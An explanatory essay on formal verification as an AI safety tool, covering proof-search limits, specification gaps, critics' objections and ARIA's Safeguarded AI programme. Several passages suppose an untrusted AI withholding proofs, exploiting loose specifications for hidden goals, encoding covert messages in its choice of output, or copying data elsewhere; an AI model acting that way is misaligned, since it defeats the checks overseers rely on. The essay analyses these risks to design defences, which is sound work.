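4. No program can do this for a consistent logic that includes basic arithmetic, as Alonzo Church and others showed in the 1930s. The old program must therefore miss infinitely many provable statements.

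The argument holds for any computable way of proposing proofs, from listing every possible text in alphabetical order to using a model trained on every proof ever written. Removing the limit doesn't help either, because a search that eventually tries every possible text will find a proof if there is one but run forever if there isn't.

The result doesn't show how often "no proof found" is wrong in practice. If an AI system has proved 99 percent of the provable statements of some kind, its failure to prove another is evidence that the statement has no proof. But an untrusted system might withhold a proof, so its failures are weaker evidence. People can avoid the problem by using only outputs with accepted proofs, but they will also reject some good outputs.

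### One case and every case

Kang and Kim distinguish two kinds of statement. A Σ₁ ("sigma-one") statement has the form "at least one thing passes a mechanical check", such as "This theorem has a proof." A single valid proof, called a witness, establishes it. A Π₁ ("pi-one") statement has the form "everything passes the check", such as "No input makes this program cause harm." One harmful input disproves it, but finding a harmless input doesn't rule out harm from others.

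Real computers have finite memory, so in principle someone could check every state a program can reach. Kang and Kim accept that Turing's theorem doesn't strictly apply to a finite machine, but reply that no one could ever complete such a check. Even 1,000 bits of memory have about 10³⁰¹ possible states.

A proof can cover every case without listing them, as the water tank's invariant covers every minute. Because a proof is a finite text, "this controller has a safety proof" is a Σ₁ statement, and one witness is enough to prove it. An untrusted system can therefore help establish that no input causes harm, because it only has to find one proof that a checker accepts.

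Some safe programs have no safety proof in a given logic, and no procedure can judge all programs, but engineers can still prove some programs safe. Kang and Kim recommend designing a system so that engineers can prove it safe before they deploy it, instead of building it first and looking for a proof afterwards.

They also list four conditions that a safety proof depends on but can't establish. The table applies them to the tank.

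| Condition | How it could fail for the tank |
|---|---|
| The checker is sound | An error in the checker lets a faulty proof through |
| The logic is consistent | The logic can prove anything, including false statements |
| The formal definitions match what people mean | The specification limits the average level over a day, which allows brief overflows |
| The model matches the real system | The pump delivers 6 litres a minute, so the level can rise from 95 to 101 |

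Inconsistency is probably the least worrying of these. Suppose someone has proved that the tank never overflows in the model, when in fact it can. Then some finite sequence of steps leads to an overflow, and the logic can confirm this by calculation. The logic would then prove both that the tank can overflow and that it can't, so it would be inconsistent. A proved safety statement is therefore true of the model as long as the logic is consistent. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent logic with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. But all proofs in the same logic share the single assumption that it is consistent, which logicians have studied for a long time, whereas every new system needs its own specification and model.

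### What a loose specification allows

An untrusted system can return any output that meets the specification. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on protecting software from AI-enabled attacks, uses sorting to illustrate how hard it is to write specifications. The faulty sorting specification in the earlier example requires the output to be in ascending order but doesn't require it to contain the input's items. Suppose the specification also requires the output to be as long as the input. The table shows what the system may return for the list 3, 1, 2 if every item must be a digit from 0 to 9.

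| Specification | Permitted outputs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ascending order | Unlimited | An empty list; 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| Ascending order and the same length | 220 | 0, 0, 0; 1, 2, 3; 7, 8, 9 |
| Ascending order and the same items, each as often as in the input | 1 | 1, 2, 3 |

An honest programmer given the middle specification would probably still write code that returns 1, 2, 3, because they know what sorting is for. An untrusted system might search the other 219 outputs for one that serves a different goal. It could also use its choice to send a hidden message, since picking one of 220 options conveys almost 8 bits, enough for a letter of the alphabet.

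Even the strictest specification in the table can allow more than one correct output when the items are records. If three customers are 40 years old, a program that sorts customers by age can put them in six different orders, and an untrusted system could always put a favoured customer first among them. If the specification and the formal model cover only the returned list, the program could also send a copy of the list to another computer without violating the specification.

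The specification for the water tank has a similar gap, because a controller that never turns on the pump also prevents overflows. The owner would have to add a minimum level, and the world model would then have to limit how fast people use the water.

The audit of CLEVER showed that such gaps are common in specifications people write. A proof that each input has only one acceptable output would close the gap for sorting numbers, but not for tasks with many good answers, such as designing a bridge or a web page. For those tasks, the specification can exclude only dangers that someone has thought of and expressed formally.

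### Honesty and harm

Honesty and harmlessness have no agreed formal definition. A specification might require every sentence in a chatbot's answer to be true, but the chatbot could still mislead people by choosing which truths to mention. It could report that a drug helped 60 of 100 patients and omit that the drug damaged the livers of five others. Dickson (2024) makes a similar point in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* about genuine photographs shown out of context. Another specification might require the chatbot to state only what it believes, but that would require defining what a belief is in a neural network with billions of numerical weights.

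Whether an answer causes harm also depends on what people do with it. Dickson points out that a developer can't know whether a reader will email the answer to a friend, post it online or put it in a political speech. People also disagree about which risks are acceptable. Ammann treats this as an open problem and wants research on how the people affected could deliberate about safety specifications and combine their preferences.

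*On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* argues that attempts to specify correct behaviour face fundamental limits, not just practical ones. Young reports a proof in it that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. This alone is not a strong objection to making AI systems supply proofs, because a program can quickly check a proposed solution to any NP-complete problem. An untrusted system could do the difficult search and leave the check to a trusted program. The lack of an agreed definition of correct behaviour is a bigger obstacle, because a checker needs a precise statement to check.

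### Critics of proofs about the physical world

Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and nobody has a complete symbolic description of the world. For example, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to verify that the software on the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, would not fail because of its own bugs. The guarantee didn't cover a defective transistor or the physical process of landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the risk in Mars missions to software, and notes that about half of all missions have failed. On these figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 percent.

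Biology is harder to model. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make dangerous DNA. Dickson replied that predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating the human body, which has an estimated 36 trillion cells. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such a proof would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

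A reader replied to Dickson that this misrepresents the proposals, which included narrower guarantees, such as that a machine cannot make certain pathogens or that AI hardware works only in a particular place. The reader is right that such guarantees don't require a simulated human body, since a program can compare each requested DNA sequence with a list of forbidden ones. But the guarantee would not cover a dangerous sequence that is missing from the list.

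Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model is accurate enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers list specific dangers and ask why each would or wouldn't occur. This objection is a good reason not to treat a proof as the whole safety case, but a written model makes it easier to find the assumption that fails. In the tank example, an engineer can measure how much the pump delivers. Ammann also proposes checking observations against the model while a system runs, which could reveal that the pump is delivering 6 litres a minute.

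Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for verification tools. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to prove that the AI system itself will always behave well, but it matters much less if people need a proof only about the system's output. The tank's controller is a short program, and its proof is equally short whether a person or an enormous neural network wrote it.

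People also must know that the proof is about the system they are using. They can check a proof about a program against the exact file they intend to run. But Dickson points out that a buyer of a DNA synthesis machine would have to inspect its circuits for defects and hidden changes, and that users of an online chatbot cannot confirm which program is answering them.

### From physical systems to cybersecurity

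The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to turn Dalrymple's ideas into working technology through a £59 million programme, described in its *Safeguarded AI*. According to Ammann, the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful real-world work under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that verify what it does.

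The programme has since narrowed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had dropped its plan to develop specialised AI systems because general models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to tools for modelling and verification. It later cancelled the second phase of its work on physical applications and made cybersecurity its priority. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

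ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams working on languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates. Another team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry and built mathematical models of its supply chains. These projects are components of Guaranteed Safe AI, but none is a powerful AI system working in the physical world under a proof. ARIA changed its plan because of the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of getting countries to agree, so the change doesn't refute the logic of the proposal.

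Ammann also acknowledges that the approach doesn't remove the need for well-behaved AI. The programme assumes that people can use AI agents for verification without trusting them blindly, but how much the agents can contribute still depends on how reliable they are and how well their goals match people's.

### Where the argument holds today

The argument works best when the output is a program or a proof and people can state precisely what they need from it.

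| Task | What the proof can establish | What people still have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Compilers | The machine code does what the source code specifies | Whether the source code is right |
| Cryptographic code | The code follows a standard or has stated security properties | Assumptions about the cryptography, and how people protect their keys |
| Parsers | No permitted input causes a crash or a memory error | Whether the parser reads files correctly |
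| Mathematics | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement is the intended one |

Experience with verified software predates current AI systems. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* reports that formal verification exposed a way for an attacker to impersonate a client in a draft of TLS 1.3, a protocol for secure internet connections. DARPA, the US defence research agency, included seL4, a small operating system kernel with a proof of correctness, in one of its projects. Ammann reports that the project's verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

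Such proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. According to Kleppmann, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C in 2009, and its proof had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimates that the work grows with the square of a program's length. By this estimate, verifying 100,000 lines would take 2,000 person-years, or 200 if AI made people ten times as fast. AI has since reduced the work much further for some properties, as the no-crash proofs by Anthropic and Theorem showed. Those proofs guarantee less than seL4's does.

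A proof protects people only if they use the verified program. Researchers spent ten years developing miTLS, a verified implementation of TLS, but few people adopted it. One reason was that programs written for the popular OpenSSL library would have needed rewriting.

Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't expect such software to match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. People will therefore keep using AI systems whose outputs have no proof. Someone can also easily turn a system that only writes verified tools into an agent by asking it for the best sequence of commands for a robot and running whatever it returns. A proof that the robot's software accepts every command wouldn't show that the resulting movements are safe for people nearby.
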